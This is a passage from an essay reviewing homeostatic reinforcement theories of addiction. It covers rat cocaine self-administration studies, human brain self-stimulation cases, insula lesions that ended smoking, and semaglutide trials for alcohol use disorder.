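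The table also shows that a larger dose reduces the number of doses taken but not the total intake, and Keramati and colleagues report that rats' total intake varies little with the dose. That is only roughly true of the rats in Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*. Those rats waited an average of 4.3 minutes after a dose of 0.25 mg, 10.7 minutes after 0.75 mg and 17.4 minutes after 1.5 mg, so they took 3.5 mg an hour at the smallest dose and 5.2 mg an hour at the largest.

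These intervals fit the older threshold rule better. Tsibulsky and Norman's equation reproduces all three with a threshold of 0.94 mg and a half-life of 12.7 minutes, though both numbers can be adjusted to fit. If h instead swings evenly around the setpoint, as in the simplified version, a dose six times as large should last more than six times as long, but here it lasted only four times as long. The full model includes a small penalty for each press, which delays small doses more than large ones and so could narrow the gap. Keramati and colleagues also tested the two rules indirectly by reducing the dose mid-session and timing the rats' next doses, and the results favoured their own rule.

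The effort of pressing also lets the model explain differences between animals. A very small dose isn't worth the effort, but because reward grows with the shortfall from the setpoint, doubling the setpoint roughly halves the smallest dose worth pressing for. An animal with a high setpoint should therefore start pressing at lower doses and reach a higher maximum rate.

### How long a session has to be

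Keramati and colleagues simulated daily sessions of 1, 3, 6 and 12 hours. Intake stayed level with 1 or 3 hours of access, rose with 6, and rose faster with 12. In the model, escalation accumulates only when access exceeds a critical length.

In the simulations, the setpoint rose during a 3-hour session by as much as it fell over the other 21 hours of the day. If it rises and falls at constant rates, it must therefore rise seven times as fast as it falls. For example, it could start at 2, rise by 0.035 an hour with cocaine and fall by 0.005 an hour without it.

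| Daily access | Rise during the session | Possible fall during the rest of the day | Net change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.035 | 0.115 | none (back at the lower limit) |
| 3 hours | 0.105 | 0.105 | none |
| 6 hours | 0.210 | 0.090 | +0.12 |
| 12 hours | 0.420 | 0.060 | +0.36 |

With 6 hours of access a day, the setpoint reaches 4 after about 17 days, and with 12 hours it takes less than 6 days. Without the lower limit, an agent with one hour of access would end each day with a lower setpoint than the day before and gradually lose interest in cocaine.

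The same arithmetic makes intake depend on past as well as present access. In a further simulation, an agent that had escalated its intake on 6 hours of access a day kept its high rate when moved to 3 hours, while an agent with no such history kept its low rate. Cutting access to one hour a day lowered the setpoint, and spacing the sessions several days apart lowered it faster, but five weeks of limited access did not restore the original level. Keramati and colleagues take this as support for advising people with addiction to abstain or to keep their use very low.

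### Punishment and relapse

Some people keep taking a drug despite serious harm, and researchers often use electric shock to look for similar behavior in rats. Keramati and colleagues added a shock to the simulation as a fixed loss for each dose, whatever the level of h. In the simplified version, suppose a shock subtracts 3 from the reward. An agent with a setpoint of 2 can get at most 1.75 from a dose of 0.5, so it stops pressing. An agent with a setpoint of 4 can get 3.75 when it has no cocaine in its body, so it still presses, but only when h is below 0.75.

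When the experimenter turns the shock off, the agent with the high setpoint still presses a few times, finds that nothing bad happens, and soon returns to its old rate. The other agent never learns that the shock is gone because it never presses. In the full simulation, however, some agents with a history of short sessions did try the lever again, and their average intake stayed low but varied widely.

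This explains why an animal might resume drug taking after punishment ends, which isn't quite the same as continuing during punishment. Intake collapsed in both groups while the shock was on. Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, also stress that only a small proportion of people who repeatedly use addictive drugs become compulsive users. In the 2017 model, by contrast, any agent that finds cocaine rewarding will escalate if its sessions are long enough. Keramati and colleagues accept a version of this point and describe their work as a model of vulnerable individuals rather than the resilient majority.

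Relapse after a small "priming" dose is harder for a homeostatic model to explain, because the dose reduces the shortfall and should make the next one less attractive. Keramati and colleagues account for this by having the agent use h as an internal cue as well as regulate it. The agent keeps separate expectations about the lever for times with and without cocaine in its body.

The simulation covered ten days of five 45-minute blocks in which the lever did nothing. The agent received no cocaine before the first two blocks and priming doses of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mg before the other three. In the first two blocks it learned that the lever no longer worked, but only for the drug-free state. A priming dose put it in the drugged state, where it still expected cocaine, so it began pressing again. The largest dose raised h above the setpoint, and the agent waited five to ten minutes before pressing.

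By the tenth day, priming had almost no effect, though the setpoint was still well above its starting level. The agent had learned that the lever was useless in both states, but its need for cocaine had hardly changed. When the lever worked again, the agent returned to its escalated intake within one 6-hour session. If the model is right, a treatment that only teaches people not to respond to a first dose would leave them just as vulnerable once the drug is available.

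### Whether cocaine tampers with a sensor

In the 2017 model, cocaine raises the internal variable h immediately and shifts its setpoint over weeks. The agent registers h correctly and its drive actually falls, so the model, read literally, contains no sensor tampering.

The difficulty is that h isn't a condition of the body like blood sugar. A rat needs sugar in its blood whatever its brain registers, but it needs activity in its dopamine-sensitive neurons only because that activity normally accompanies things that do matter, such as food and mating. Suppose a robot regulates the voltage on the wire from its charge gauge. If it clips a spare cell to the wire, the voltage rises but the battery stays as flat as before. An engineer would call this successful regulation if the regulated variable is the voltage, but tampering if what matters is the charge. Tampering seems the better description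 of cocaine's effect, because the drug moves a signal that normally stands for the animal's welfare without improving that welfare.

Experiments on what rats regulate support the same conclusion. Rats taking cocaine hold dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at a high and fairly steady level, and drugs that block dopamine receptors make them take cocaine more often. *Differential effects of acute and chronic antagonist and an irreversible antagonist treatment* describes rats that received EEDQ, a compound that permanently disables dopamine and other receptors. A day later, the average time between doses had fallen from 367 to 173 seconds, and it took 7 to 10 days to return to normal as the effect wore off. These rats were keeping far more cocaine in their bodies than before, so they can't have been regulating the amount of cocaine, and were instead regulating something further along the path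 from the drug to its effect, closer to a sensor's reading.

The rise in setpoint that Keramati and colleagues model could instead be a loss of sensitivity in the sensor. With fewer working receptors, the same amount of dopamine has a smaller effect, and a rat responds as it would to a higher setpoint. In part of their model, they set the availability of D2 receptors, one of the main types of dopamine receptor, to 1,000 divided by the setpoint, so availability falls from 10 to 5 as the setpoint rises from 100 to 200. Cocaine users and monkeys with long access to the drug have fewer available D2 receptors, but studies of rats whose cocaine intake has escalated have not consistently found this loss.

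Another problem with the model is that an animal whose h is already at its setpoint would get no reward from its first dose. Yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so the model implies that most of them start with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages deprive rats of the stimulation they need, and they cite many experiments in which company, novel objects or other rewards reduced drug taking. They admit that there is no objective measure of the deficit apart from drug taking. Until there is one, the explanation risks being circular, because the deficit would be inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

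### Plans or habits

In reinforcement learning, a habit is a tendency to repeat actions that were rewarded in the past, whereas planning uses knowledge of the world to predict what each action will bring. Redish's 2004 model and much of the work since treat addiction as a habit that is no longer under control. The agent in the 2017 model instead plans, predicting how much cocaine each course of action will deliver and how far that would reduce its drive, and chooses accordingly. On this view, compulsive drug seeking is a reasonable response to a need that has become very strong.

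Keramati and colleagues argue that rats plan their drug intake rather than act from habit, mainly because the intake is regular. An agent that learned by habit to press a lever for homeostatic reward would assign pressing a high value while h was low, and would keep pressing after h had passed the setpoint. After several bad outcomes, the value would become negative, and the agent would avoid the lever even when h had fallen far below the setpoint. Its intake would alternate between binges and long periods without the drug. Real rats take the drug at a steady pace, even after their intake has escalated.

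The argument applies only to habits that ignore the state of the body. An agent that stores separate values for pressing at low h and at high h can learn to press only when h is low, without planning. Keramati and colleagues already give their agent a cue about its internal state to explain priming. The cue would have to distinguish finer differences in h than "cocaine" and "no cocaine", but whether it could depends on how well rats sense their own state, not on how they decide. Tsibulsky and Norman's even simpler rule produces steady intake without habits or plans.

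They also argue that people often have to find money, a dealer and a safe place before they can take a drug, and that a fixed habit can't adapt to all the obstacles on the way. This is good evidence that people plan how to get drugs, but weaker evidence about why they want them, because a person can plan carefully to reach a goal that they value for bad reasons. In Keramati and Gutkin's 2013 layered model, habits favour the drug even when the person's plans favour food, and the later work doesn't rule out that conflict.

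A planner with an accurate model of its situation would also have a reason to avoid cocaine. If the setpoint rises from 2 to 4 while the regulated variable h is at zero, drive rises from 4 to 16, and an agent rewarded for the total reduction in drive would receive −12. But the agent Keramati and colleagues describe values each dose by the relief it expects from that dose and doesn't plan for the setpoint's slow rise. As a result, it regulates h well from hour to hour but increases its own need over several weeks.

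## Experiments on rats that can take cocaine

The 2017 model predicts how often a rat will take cocaine, which researchers can count precisely in self-administration experiments. They thread a thin tube into a rat's jugular vein, bring the other end out through the skin of its back and connect it to a motorised syringe. When the rat presses a lever, the syringe delivers a dose over about four seconds. A light comes on above the lever, and further presses do nothing for the next 20 to 40 seconds. Serge Ahmed's laboratory in Bordeaux, which produced much of the evidence, usually gives doses of 0.25 mg.

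*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out that in most of these experiments, the rat can only take the drug or leave it. Such experiments measure how much cocaine a rat takes, but not how much it values cocaine compared with other things. Experiments that offer a second reward give a very different impression of the drug.

### One hour a day or six

*Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1998 experiment in which Ahmed and Koob gave 12 rats access to cocaine for one hour a day and another 12 access for six. Intake stayed low and steady in the one-hour group. In the six-hour group it was significantly above its starting level by the fifth session and kept rising over the 22 sessions. The six-hour rats also came to take more than the one-hour group in the first hour of a session, so the rise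 wasn't just due to having more time.

In a later experiment with the same two schedules, the six-hour group's total intake rose from about 76 injections a session to 125 within 12 days. Its intake in the first hour reached almost twice that of the one-hour group. Ahmed and Koob's follow-up, *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), gives a first-hour intake "200% greater", which would literally mean three times as much. But when they offered both groups doses from 31 to 250 micrograms, the six-hour group took nearly twice as much cocaine as the one-hour group, so a doubling is the safer figure. After Ahmed and Koob cut these rats back to one hour a day, their intake fell slowly and was still raised two months later.

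Other laboratories have reproduced this escalation many times. *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity* reports it, as does *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, which used 17 to 37 rats per group. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments failed to reproduce it, but describe these as a small minority. They built their model to reproduce escalation, so its doing so is not an independent test of the model.

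Koob's group also implanted electrodes in rats' brains and measured, twice a day, the weakest current that each rat would work to receive. This threshold rose from session to session in rats with six hours of access to cocaine, but not in rats with one hour or none. It rose before cocaine intake did, and intake grew most in the rats whose threshold rose fastest (correlation 0.78). *The dark side of emotion* reports similar results for methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine.

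These thresholds are evidence, separate from drug taking, that a deficit grows during long access. They partly answer the objection that the deficit in the 2017 model is inferred only from drug taking, but they can't show that laboratory rats have a deficit before their first dose.

### Rats that respond to smaller doses

A rat might double its intake because its setpoint has doubled, or because each dose has half its former effect. Ordinary doses can't distinguish these explanations, since the rat needs twice as many doses to stay level in both cases. Very small doses should distinguish them. A rat with a higher setpoint has a larger shortfall to relieve, so it is more likely to press for a small dose, whereas a rat that gets less effect from the drug should ignore small doses that it used to work for. The electrode experiment is evidence against a weaker effect, because a test dose of cocaine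 increased the rats' responsiveness to the current by as much after escalation as before.

Keramati and colleagues looked at small doses in data that Ahmed's laboratory published in 2007. Among 17 rats, those that started responding at lower doses also reached higher maximum rates of infusion (p < 0.01). The model predicts this pattern if the rats have different setpoints, but not if they differ only in sensitivity to the drug, because halving the effect of every dose doubles the dose at which a rat starts responding but leaves its maximum rate unchanged.

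However, the correlation could also arise among rats with identical setpoints. Once a rat responds steadily, it takes fewer doses per hour as the dose gets larger, so its maximum rate tends to occur near the smallest dose it will work for. In the earlier example, an agent with a setpoint of 2 took 5.5 units an hour at every dose. If one such agent ignores doses below 0.5, its rate peaks at about 11 doses an hour. If another is less put off by the effort and accepts doses as small as 0.25, its rate peaks at about 22. A stronger test would compare the same rats at large doses, where only a higher setpoint should make a rat take more cocaine.

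In *The ascending limb of the cocaine unit dose–response function in rats*, Desai, Tron Esqueda and Norman (2023) question whether responses to small doses measure reward. Norman, who helped to devise the satiety threshold, adds a lower limit. In this theory, a rat presses the lever only while the level of cocaine in its body is above the lower limit and below the satiety threshold.

Desai and colleagues tested five rats with six doses, from 0.1 to 3 micromoles per kilogram of body weight. When an injection required one press, the rats took all the available injections at every dose except the lowest, where they took 64 per cent. When an injection required 50 presses, they took 4 per cent at the lowest dose, 43 to 66 per cent at the next three, and all of them at the two highest. Averaged over all sessions, the rate of injections first rose with the dose and then fell, but in the sessions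 that rats completed, it only fell as the dose increased.

A rough calculation shows why the rats might have given up. Fifty presses took between 1 and 1.8 minutes. A rat with 5 micromoles of cocaine per kilogram in its body, and a half-life of 8.2 minutes, clears about 0.4 to 0.7 micromoles per kilogram in that time. A dose of 0.3 is too small to replace that amount, while a dose of 1.5 is more than enough. The smallest dose a rat will work for may therefore depend partly on how fast it presses. Faster pressers would also have a higher maximum rate, so differences in pressing speed could also produce the correlation in the 17 rats without any difference in setpoint.

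### An unannounced cut in the dose

The second test in the 2017 paper concerns when a rat takes its next dose. In the older threshold models, the rat presses the lever when its drug level falls to the same point, whatever the dose size. In the homeostatic model, the drug level swings evenly around the setpoint, so the rat lets it fall further before taking a large dose.

The two rules can look identical until the dose changes. In the table, which uses the simplified model with a half-life of 15 minutes, the dose falls from 1 to 0.125.

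| | Homeostatic model, setpoint 2 | Threshold model, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Level at which the agent takes a dose of 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Time between doses of 1 | 11.1 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| First response to the cut | about four doses in quick succession | one dose |
| Level at which it then takes a dose of 0.125 | 1.94 | 1.5 |
| Time between doses of 0.125 | 81 seconds | 104 seconds |

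The homeostatic agent has no information about the cut, so it waits until the level falls to 1.5 as usual. The next dose raises the level only to 1.625, well short of the setpoint, and the agent then presses as fast as the lever allows until the level reaches the setpoint. The threshold agent's level never falls below the threshold, so it has no deficit to make up and settles into pressing at a faster, steady rate.

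Keramati and colleagues ran this experiment with 21 rats in two-hour sessions. Each press delivered 1 mg in the first hour and 0.125 mg in the second, with no signal of the change. The first two intervals after the cut were significantly shorter than the intervals between the tenth and twentieth doses, as the homeostatic model predicts.

This is the best evidence for the homeostatic rule over a fixed threshold, but the burst might reflect frustration rather than an attempt to reach a setpoint. Animals often respond faster for a while when a reward of any kind suddenly shrinks or stops. Cutting a food reward in the same way for rats that aren't hungry would help to distinguish between these explanations. The average intervals also come from the last three sessions, when the rats had already experienced the cut, whereas the model's explanation assumes that the agent doesn't expect it.

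### Predictions left open

A more direct test would measure cocaine or dopamine just before each press. If the homeostatic model is right, the level should be lower when the dose is larger. Keramati and colleagues did not test this, or their simulated results for three-hour access and for the quick return to escalated intake after priming has lost its effect. They also did not test their prediction that a shorter time-out after each dose should produce a bigger opening burst and a longer pause.

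The 2023 experiment is relevant to the prediction about levels, although Desai and colleagues designed it for another purpose. When one press delivered a dose, the calculated level at the moment of injection averaged 6.1 micromoles per kilogram with doses of 1.5 micromoles per kilogram, and 4.9 with doses of 3. If the threshold were fixed, the two levels would be the same. The simplified homeostatic model predicts that the level would fall by 0.75, half the difference between the doses, and it fell by 1.2.

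The same model predicts levels above 6.1 for the four smaller doses, but the level stayed between 4.9 and 6.1 at every dose. The full model's penalty for each press might account for this. The experiment doesn't decide between the theories, because it used five rats and the levels were calculated rather than measured.

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the wider theory with salt instead of cocaine. Rats that lack sodium seek out strong salt solutions that they would otherwise avoid. The team fitted simulated agents to such rats' choices, then compared the agents' prediction errors with dopamine recordings from earlier experiments that two of its members had worked on. In five sodium-depleted rats, the first five infusions of salt solution into the mouth released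 more dopamine than the next five. The agents' prediction errors also shrank as their sodium deficit closed.

This supports the idea that the learning signal depends on need. The quantitative match is weaker evidence, because Duriez and colleagues scaled both sets of numbers to agree on the first five infusions, so only the size of the drop was left to predict. The study also can't show whether cocaine raises a setpoint.

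### Sweet water or cocaine

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues added a second lever to the cage. One lever delivered 0.25 mg of cocaine, and the other gave the rat 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each daily session had 12 trials, ten minutes apart. In the first four, the levers appeared one at a time so the rat could sample each reward twice. In the other eight, both levers appeared together and the rat could choose only one.

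The main test used 43 rats that had never had cocaine or sweeteners. They significantly preferred the sweet lever from the second day, and only one of them (2.3 per cent) ended up preferring cocaine. Lenoir and colleagues report that 94 per cent of animals preferred saccharin. The cocaine was clearly active, because it made the rats run about, and rats chose it over plain water.

An obvious reply is that the terms of the choice favoured the sweet water. Lenoir and colleagues therefore changed the terms in smaller groups.

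| Change | Rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine dose raised from 0.25 to 1.5 mg, half the dose that causes convulsions | 11 | No change in preference |
| Sweet water delayed by up to 18 seconds (cocaine takes about 6 to act) | 11 | Slightly weaker preference for sweet water |
| Price of both rewards raised from 2 presses to 8 | 10 | Stronger preference for sweet water |
| Sugar in place of saccharin | 10 | Same preference for the sweet drink |
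| Six hours of cocaine a day for 18 days beforehand | 11 | No rat preferred cocaine |

The last result is hard to reconcile with any model in which drug use makes the drug more valuable. The 11 rats had raised their intake from 7.3 to 26 mg a day, but they switched to sweet water within days. In Redish's 2004 model, every dose adds to the value of cocaine, so enough doses should raise it above the value of any fixed alternative. In the homeostatic model, doubling the setpoint from 2 to 4 raises the reward for a first dose of 0.5 from 1.75 to 3.75. That increase should have led at least some rats to choose cocaine, unless sweet water was worth several times as much as cocaine to begin with.

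*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a way to measure how much more rats value sweet water than cocaine. The experimenters required two lever presses for cocaine and gradually raised the number required for sweet water, up to 16 times as many, until the preference of 11 rats reversed. The ratio of sweet water presses to cocaine presses at which a rat chooses both equally often gives their relative value. If escalation doubles the reward from cocaine, this ratio should fall by about half, which a simple count of preferences could easily miss.

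Lenoir and colleagues also compared 18 published studies and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet drinks do. So rats don't simply choose whatever releases the most dopamine there. They may choose the sweet water partly because cocaine is also unpleasant. Rats new to the drug waited about 49 seconds before trying the cocaine lever and 6 seconds before trying the sweet one. But unpleasantness may not fully explain the choice, because rats with a history of long access no longer hesitated significantly longer over cocaine and still preferred the sweet water.

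Experiments on monkeys have given different results. In older experiments, most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over food even as they lost dangerous amounts of weight. Lenoir and colleagues point out that the food was usually not very sweet, or took ten times as much effort to get as the drug. But in one study that offered both on equal terms, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a one-gram sugar pellet. The preference for sweetness may be weaker in primates, or a dry pellet may be a poor substitute for a sweet drink.

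### Company or cocaine

Venniro and colleagues reported in 2018 that rats also prefer company to drugs. *What does a dollar mean to you?* summarises their 2021 work, in which a lever gave rats access to another rat. Every rat chose company over cocaine every time, except when the researchers delayed the meeting considerably or combined it with punishment. Like the preference for sweet water, this preference is strong but depends on the conditions.

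Social contact might compete with cocaine by satisfying a separate and stronger need, or by reducing the same deficit that cocaine reduces. Keramati and colleagues suggest the second explanation when they blame bare cages for rats' interest in the drug, and experiments on living conditions lend it some support. In the "Rat Park" experiments, rats in a large, furnished colony drank much less morphine than rats caged alone. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* adds that isolation generally increases later self-administration of cocaine, heroin, alcohol and amphetamine.

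But defeat by another rat also increases cocaine intake, so stress could explain part of the effect. According to *Friend of the Devil*, rats housed in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had it, a difference that a need for company alone would not produce.

### What lever pressing can show about reward

Almost any rat with six hours of daily access to cocaine will escalate its intake, but few develop anything like addiction. *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat* (2004) found three behaviours that resemble the diagnostic criteria for addiction in people in only a small proportion of rats taking cocaine. Researchers can't identify that minority from an average intake curve. In *The science of making drug-addicted animals*, Ahmed (2012) calls the field a sort of reverse psychiatry, because researchers start with healthy animals and try to make them addicted.

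Lever-press counts can show that a rat regulates something and that long access to cocaine raises the level it maintains. They are poor evidence that reward is a fall in drive, because a threshold rule that doesn't involve reward reproduces most of the same behaviour. To test that theory, an experimenter has to change the internal variable directly and see whether the same outcome becomes more or less rewarding. Researchers can do this with salt by removing sodium from the body, but to do it with cocaine they first have to know what the variable is.

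Keramati and colleagues tentatively propose that the regulated variable is the output of neurons in the nucleus accumbens that carry D1 dopamine receptors and become more active under cocaine. They predict that changing the activity of these neurons should affect escalation. If the proposal is right, raising their activity by other means should make a rat take less cocaine, because the rat would have a smaller deficit when it reached the lever.

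## Evidence from people: electrodes, brain injury, hormone drugs and surveys

One patient's case loosely parallels the prediction that raising activity in the nucleus accumbens should reduce drug taking. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes a man who received deep brain stimulation, a steady train of electrical pulses from an implanted electrode, in his nucleus accumbens to treat an anxiety disorder. His anxiety didn't improve, but his alcohol dependence did. A single case can't confirm the prediction, and deep brain stimulation sometimes seems to work by silencing brain tissue rather than exciting it.

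Unlike rats, people can report what they feel, but researchers can't give healthy volunteers a stroke or six hours of cocaine a day. Most of the human evidence has similar weaknesses because illness, accident or personal choice usually determined who was exposed to what. The exception is trials of hormone drugs, in which researchers assign the treatment at random.

### Patients who stimulated their own brains

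The closest human counterpart to Olds and Milner's rats is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay for sensation deep in the brain. Her doctors were using it to treat chronic pain, but the current also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes from the case report, Portenoy and colleagues' *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986). She ran the stimulator at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength. At worst she did this all day, neglecting her hygiene and family, and she developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back.

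Portenoy and colleagues found that during stimulation the left side of her body weakened and lost sensation, her verbal abilities declined, and her level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. Over two years she developed frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. This is wireheading in a fairly strict sense, since she altered the machinery that delivered the reward while her health got worse. Her requests for help also suggest that her considered plans differed from what she did when she held the dial, as in the layered model of plans and habits.

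A larger but less reliable set of cases comes from the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University in New Orleans. According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000), the programme began in 1950 and involved about 100 patients over three decades. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* describes the best-known patient, a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. He was given a button that stimulated his septal area, the region that Olds and Milner's rats also stimulated. He once pressed it 1,200 times in three hours, an average of once every nine seconds. In other sessions he pressed it 900 and 1,500 times, and he protested whenever the staff took it away.

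B-19 had epilepsy, depression and a history of drug abuse, and he was in police custody when he agreed to take part. Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein later accused Heath of lacking proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. Koivuniemi and Otto add that a 1963 report from the same group, on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight parts of his brain, does not mention his consent. The button counts may well be accurate, but the claims about what the stimulation did for the patients deserve little trust.

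Even an accurate count of button presses doesn't measure pleasure. Heath's own 1963 paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) describes what appear to be the same two patients. One had narcolepsy, a disorder of sudden sleep, and carried a stimulator with a built-in counter for 17 weeks. He used his septal button most. It made him feel as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The woman with the thalamic electrode didn't reach orgasm from her bursts of current either. Both may have kept pressing partly because the current aroused them without bringing them to orgasm.

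Delgado also summarises a series of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, with 643 electrode contacts between them. Stimulation made patients relaxed and comfortable at 360 contacts and was unpleasant at about 200. Patients became strongly euphoric and asked for more at only eight, just over 1 per cent. At three others, they enjoyed the current at first, then felt completely satisfied and wanted no more for a while. A current might do this if it entered the loop before the brain compares the body with its setpoint, because it could then satisfy a need as well as excite pursuit. But three contacts are too few to establish that, and nobody traced which circuits they reached.

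Surgeons now choose electrode sites more carefully. *The Heart Asks Pleasure First* (Coenen, Schlaepfer and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than 75 people treated for severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway where rats press especially vigorously for current. During test stimulation in the operating theatre, patients became more alert and sometimes talked about things they would like to do, such as going on holiday with their spouse. They rarely described pleasure beyond that, and some disliked the sensation, which they compared to having too much caffeine. These are informal observations of sedated patients over five to ten minutes, and the surgeons controlled the current. They make it less likely that any electrode in a reward pathway will produce a compulsive user, but they don't show what these patients would do if they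 controlled the current themselves.

Patients often enjoy a change in the current. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who got a "morphine like" feeling from switching his implant off and on. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience* reports interviews with 18 patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Seven described unusually high spirits after a change of settings, typically an increase in voltage. The feeling lasted about two days, and most of the seven wished it had lasted longer. This is consistent with a homeostatic reward, since a steady current stops reducing drive once it has had its effect, but it is also consistent with a reward prediction error or an opponent process. The woman with the thalamic electrode also relied on bursts, but she kept a strong current running between them.

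### Smokers who lost the urge

The insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain, receives signals from the heart, gut and other organs. Researchers think it represents the state of the body and turns it into conscious feeling. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi and colleagues studied 69 people who had been smokers when they suffered brain damage. Of the 13 who quit after damage that included the insula, 12 did so immediately and easily, without relapsing and with no remaining urge to smoke. Of the 19 who quit after damage elsewhere, 4 quit this way.

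The strength of this design is its comparison with other brain injuries, because a stroke anywhere in the brain is a good reason to stop smoking. But the patients had to remember how they had felt when they quit, sometimes years earlier. Later studies avoided this by following people from the time of the stroke. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* describes 156 smokers in hospital with strokes. Those with insula damage were more likely to stay off cigarettes for three months, and they had fewer withdrawal symptoms and cravings. The effect was not always as complete as in Naqvi's cases. According to *The Insula*, some patients with insula damage relapsed, though they tended to go longer before relapsing than patients whose strokes had spared it. Another three-month study of stroke patients, which Przemysław Bieńkowski and colleagues published in 2010, didn't find a clear link between insula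 damage and quitting.

*Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* cites evidence that injury to the basal ganglia alone can end a smoking addiction, and that injury to both the basal ganglia and the insula does so more often. It also lists individual cases, including a person who had used alcohol, cocaine, opiates and several other drugs for more than ten years. After a methadone overdose damaged the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, this person no longer got pleasure from drugs and passed four urine tests over six months. Strokes often damage the insula and the basal ganglia together, so it is difficult to attribute the effect to the insula alone.

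In 2022, Juho Joutsa and colleagues studied 129 smokers with brain damage, using scans of 1,000 other people to work out which regions each damaged spot is normally connected to. The injuries that ended smoking were in many places, but they tended to share a pattern of connections that included the insula, the lateral prefrontal cortex and part of the cingulate cortex. The same pattern was associated with a lower risk of alcohol problems in a separate group. This could explain why injuries in such different places ended smoking, although the connections are averages from other people's brains, not measurements of the patients' own.

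*The insula in nicotine use disorder* reports that switching off the insula in rats reduced nicotine seeking without affecting behaviour towards food. Insula damage might stop craving by cutting off the brain's reading of the body, like a sensor stuck at "no deficit", but a person with such a general failure should lose interest in food as well. The insula therefore can't be the only sensor for every need, and it may matter more for learned urges than for hunger.

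*Anterior insula stimulation suppresses appetitive behavior while inducing forebrain activation* notes that, in brain scans, people who use cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or cannabis tend to have less grey matter in the insula, as do people dependent on alcohol. If losing the insula ended addiction, we might expect a smaller one to protect against it. But a partial loss could make bodily signals less reliable without removing them, or drug use could shrink the insula. Scans taken at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right.

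### Craving as an estimate of the body's state

Xiaosi Gu and Francesca Filbey proposed in 2017 that craving is the brain's estimate of a bodily state that it can't observe directly. The brain combines what it expects, from experience and from cues such as a cigarette packet, with the signals that actually arrive from the body, and it gives more weight to whichever is more reliable:

estimated deficit = (weight of expectation × expected deficit + weight of signal × signalled deficit) / (sum of the weights)

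Suppose a smoker's body signals a deficit of 2, but the sight of the packet leads the brain to expect 8. If the brain weights the two equally, it estimates a deficit of 5. If it gives the signal four times the weight of the expectation, it estimates 3.2. When drive is the squared deficit, a cigarette that relieves 2 units reduces drive by 4 at the true deficit, but appears to reduce it by 16 at an estimated deficit of 5. A person can therefore crave a drug strongly while the body needs little, even if the sensor and setpoint are working normally.

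*Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers* (Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2016) provides some support for the model. Smokers' beliefs about nicotine affected both their craving and their insula activity, which shouldn't happen if craving simply tracks the drug. The model can also accommodate craving that grows during early abstinence, which is hard for homeostatic models to explain because the setpoint should then be falling. If withdrawal signals become less reliable while the expectation stays strong, the weights shift and the estimate in the example rises from 3.2 to 5. But the pattern itself is uncertain. *Incubation of craving* (Gu, 2018) notes that craving rises steadily in some studies but later falls again in others.

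To explain why some patients with insula damage lose the urge to smoke, the model has to place the combined estimate, or at least part of the expectation, in the insula. If the insula only carried the body's signal, losing it would leave the brain with the expectation alone. The smoker's estimate would go up to 8, and no cigarette could bring it down. A 2007 commentary on Naqvi's result, *Interoceptive Basis to Craving*, similarly argued that smoking cues generate bodily feelings of tension, perhaps more than nicotine withdrawal does, and that these patients could no longer represent those feelings.

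*Treatment Approaches for Interoceptive Dysfunctions in Drug Addiction* makes a related proposal that drug motivation comes from a "body prediction error", the difference between the internal state a person experiences and the one they expected. It also suggests that people who sense their bodies poorly are at greater risk of dependence. That would fit the finding that drug users have smaller insulas better than it would fit the lesion results. The approach still needs more testing, according to the paper.

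### Drugs that imitate a satiety hormone

After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which helps to control blood sugar and reduces appetite. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, activates the same receptors for days at a time. It is a medical form of sensor tampering, because it gives the brain a signal of food that the person hasn't eaten. If it also makes people drink less alcohol, then hunger regulation and the reward from alcohol probably share some mechanisms.

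Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, randomly assigned 48 adults to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. All had alcohol use disorder, mostly of moderate severity, and none was trying to cut down. Before treatment and again after about eight weeks, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. They could earn money by delaying drinking for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked.

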